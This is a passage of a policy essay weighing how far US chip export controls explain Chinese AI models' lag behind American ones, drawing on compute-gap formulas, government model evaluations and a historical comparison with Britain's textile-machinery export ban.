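The formula treats each country as if it used all its chips for one training run. In practice, companies divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers. If American companies used 30 per cent of their computing power for training and Chinese companies used 60 per cent, a national gap of 8.1 times would shrink to about 4 times for training. The ratio also depends on which large training runs are compared. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 33 times as much computing power as training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while GPT-5, which scored higher than Grok 4, took only 4.4 times as much as Qwen3-Max.

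Copying shortens the lag further. A developer can download a published model, read how another company built it, or train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China (2026). How much this helped them is unknown. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Chinese scores on one popular index have risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite the Americans' advantage in chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could the advantage a follower has in knowing which approaches work.

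Experiments have the opposite effect. Developers discover better methods partly by training many small models, so the country with more chips should discover more of these methods. If it keeps them secret, f is higher for that country than for its rival, and the true lag is longer than the formula gives.

The formula also leaves out how many people or AI agents a country can serve. Here the ratio matters directly, since ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model. A country could trail by only six months in quality and still do a tenth as much work with AI. scaling01 therefore thinks the usual lag understates the American advantage in a real contest. In Observatorio Global's digest of the debate, *US-Chinese AI model*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute takes the similar view that the controls have not stopped China's AI development but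 do slow its expansion.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the lag by giving models from both countries the same tasks. It uses a method from educational testing, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. The lag is the time since American models reached the same ability.

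In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. The tests DeepSeek chose to report implied only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public, so developers could not easily have trained for them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On hacking tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for the same model's hacking skills, shorter than the six to ten months for models released during most of 2025.

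Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close most of the remaining gap in July 2026. It beat the best American models in tests of designing web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). scaling01 compared it with earlier American models on two general indexes and got very different answers:

| Chinese model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | 8 months |
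| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01's estimate on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |

Short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers have concentrated on those skills. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was much weaker at other tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

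Percentage figures can make the gap look smaller still. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. Such figures mean little unless we know how difficult the tests were, as CAISI's ratings show. CAISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. If DeepSeek's model solves half of a set of hard tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent. If DeepSeek's model solves 95 per cent of a set of easy tasks, GPT-5.5 should be less than five percentage points ahead.

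Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because the same difference in scores takes less time to cover when the best models are improving faster. At 14 points a year, a lag of seven months is about 8 points. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by the same 8 points, but by only four months. That implies the closed models were gaining about 24 points a year. The leading open-weight models of mid-2026 were Chinese, though not all open-weight models are. The apparent narrowing from seven months to four may therefore reflect faster improvement in the best American models more than a smaller difference in ability.

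All of these lags are measured from the date when American models reached China's present level. China can take longer to reach the present American level. scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match the overall score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview between December 2026 and March 2027, eight and a half to eleven months after Anthropic announced it. A Chinese model caught up sooner in one skill, building hacking tools. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September that the newest model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The committee concludes that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in hacking. Five months is only slightly less than six, but Zhipu published its model, whereas Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the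 danger.

In the most recent assessment, however, Ahmed reported in late November that the lag might grow to nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation. Most of the 2026 tests gave a lag of four to eight months, so an average of about seven still seems reasonable.

### How much of the lag the controls explain

The controls are not the only cause of the lag. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing at Chinese companies to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was more than twice that, and much of it came from American buyers.

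The formula can divide the lag between the two causes. If G is the actual compute gap and G₀ is the gap without controls, the controls' share of the lag that comes from computing is

share = log(G ÷ G₀) ÷ log G

f cancels out, so G₀ is the only value left to guess. Before the controls, China accounted for 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If it had bought the same share of the world's AI chips, and American companies had bought three-quarters of the rest, G₀ would be about 2.1. With an actual gap of 8.1, the controls would then explain 64 per cent of the lag due to computing. If American companies had outspent Chinese ones by enough to make G₀ 4, the controls would explain 34 per cent.

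That calculation covers only the part of the lag that computing power causes. Distillation may hide so much of that part that the controls cause a longer lag than the entire measured one. Epoch AI's average starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it includes no earlier period for comparison.

Changes over time don't settle the question either. The national compute gap grew from about 8 to 12 during 2026, which should add about three months to the lag if f is 4.5. But most tests up to the summer showed no increase in the lag. Developers may have needed more time to install the new chips and train models on them, or the extra American chips may have gone mostly to serving customers.

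Forecasters have also underestimated what Chinese companies can do with few chips. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" days before Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. The model still fell short of the best American ones, so the prediction was not exactly wrong, but Kimi K3 came closer than most people expected.

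### The objection from efficiency

Critics of the controls argue that better software can make up for missing chips. Their best-known example is DeepSeek, which trained its models on H800s despite the slow links between those chips. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) added Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, then the largest open model of its type. Tencent stated in its published notes that it trained the model on H20s, which were legal to export to China at the time.

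Gupta and colleagues read Tencent's code to see how it had managed this. The model has many specialised parts and uses only some of them for each fragment of text, so it does less arithmetic. Tencent stored most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 and divided the model's parameters among many chips. It also let the chips exchange data directly instead of through the computer's main processor. The H20's large memory helped because each chip could hold more of the model. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such advances "have eroded the moat" that the controls created.

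Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. They describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its total processing performance (TPP) is only 15 per cent of the H100's. They also call Hunyuan-Large state-of-the-art mainly by comparing it with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, rather than the best closed ones. Tencent's success still shows that the 2023 thresholds left China with a useful training chip.

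More efficient methods also help the country with more chips. If a new method halves the computing a model needs and both countries use it, each can do twice as much with its chips and the gap remains 8.1. A method narrows the gap only while the country with fewer chips keeps it secret, but DeepSeek and Tencent both published their models and described their methods. American developers disclose less, so China shares more than it learns, leaving aside what it learns by distillation.

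This reply is convincing if the aim is to stay ahead, but not if the aim is to stop China from gaining a particular capability, which the controls can only delay. Suppose that a model able to attack computer networks takes 10^26 operations to train, almost five months' work for 10,000 H200s. If f is 4.5, in two years the same chips will be able to train an equally capable model in about a week, however many chips American companies have by then.

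Defenders of the controls also point out that the early Chinese successes relied on legally bought chips. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. Gupta and colleagues themselves describe companies stockpiling chips whenever they expected new restrictions. DeepSeek's results are therefore better evidence about the loose rules of 2022 than about the later, stricter ones.

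That argument grows weaker each year. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released almost three years after the H800 ban, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Old stockpiles alone seem unlikely to explain such a large model, but smuggled or rented chips might. If they do, Kimi K3 is evidence of weak enforcement as well as efficiency.

### The objection from adaptation

The controls could also speed up the development of Chinese chips, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips turn to Huawei, which can spend some of the revenue on designing better chips.

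China's government was trying to replace foreign chips long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and included chips in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. It has also limited purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200, which suggests that it would have protected Huawei even without the controls. The controls probably brought forward some spending on Chinese chips, but lifting them would not have returned the whole market to Nvidia.

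Huawei is limited more by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than by demand, so more orders in the short run mostly raise its prices. The extra profit can pay for new factories, but the United States and its allies restrict sales of the best machines to equip them. These restrictions are the strongest reply to the objection, because a country that can't buy the machines will have trouble using the extra revenue to make more chips.

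The equipment controls have large gaps, though. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment, and that weak checks after a sale let Chinese factories keep restricted machines running. So the controls limit the sophistication of Chinese chips much more than the number of factories China can build. That fits Huawei's record of greatly increasing its chip output each year without catching up with Nvidia's best chips.

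The cost to American companies has been small so far. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue in one quarter later that year. Lost Chinese sales hardly reduce the money Nvidia can spend on research as long as other customers want more chips than it can make. The cost would rise if supply caught up with demand, or if Huawei began to win Nvidia's customers in other countries.

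### Static and dynamic estimates

Most estimates of the compute gap take Chinese production as given. But if lost imports encourage Chinese companies to build more factories, the controls may look less effective after their first year.

How much this matters depends on growth rates. If American additions of computing power grow by a factor g each year and are now G times China's, then China will draw level in T years only if its own additions grow each year by a factor of

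g × G^(1/T)

The United States is estimated to add 16 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Worldwide sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If American additions keep growing at that rate, China's would have to grow 4.4-fold a year to match them in five years, or 3.3-fold a year to match them in ten. Even if Chinese production doubled every year, the gap in new computing power would still widen by a quarter annually.

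The American growth rate may not last, because data centres need electricity and investors need returns. If it slowed to 1.5-fold a year, China would need to grow 2.6-fold a year to catch up in five years. The dynamic objection is therefore much stronger if the AI boom slows down than if it continues.

A static estimate can also make a lead look less durable than it is. If better AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, a lead of a few months could grow by itself. scaling01's trend lines on Epoch AI's index give this some support, with Anthropic gaining 25 points a year and Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese developer, gaining 16. But those lines are based on few models, and on the Artificial Analysis index the same method projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027.

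### Britain's ban on exporting textile machines

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap created by export controls will last long. Their main historical example is Britain, which restricted the export of textile machinery and knowledge during the first industrial revolution. They call the restrictions "wholly unsuccessful" in preventing the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe, and note that Britain abolished them in the mid-nineteenth century. They read economic history as suggesting that a leading country does better to invest in new technology than to restrict exports.

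The best-known case supports them in that the technology did spread despite the ban, but it also shows how long that can take. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run such machines as an apprentice in Derbyshire, emigrated in 1789 and had copies working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The delay was about two decades, though some of it would have occurred without the ban because America had few mechanics and little industry. A ban that fails to stop a technology can still delay it, and most supporters of chip controls would be satisfied if they delayed China by even five years.

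The comparison holds best for knowledge. Slater carried the design in his head, so customs officers could not seize it. Similarly, published AI models and training methods cross borders easily, and engineers can fly to Malaysia with their data and rent chips there. As in Britain, the restrictions also create a conflict between sellers who want foreign customers and a government that wants to keep its lead.

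The comparison with spinning frames holds less well for the chips themselves. A good mechanic with wood, iron and a few tools could build a spinning frame from memory, and others could then copy it. A smuggled B300 doesn't help a Chinese factory make another one without the machines that print its circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of those machines. A spinning frame also stayed useful for many years, whereas an AI chip loses much of its relative value within two or three. Smugglers therefore have to keep bringing in new chips to maintain China's position.

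Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that Huawei's production will shrink relative to Nvidia's by 2027. This growing hardware gap is evidence against their own conclusion. The British precedent would become much more relevant if China learned to build advanced lithography machines itself, because it could then expand chip production without imported tools.
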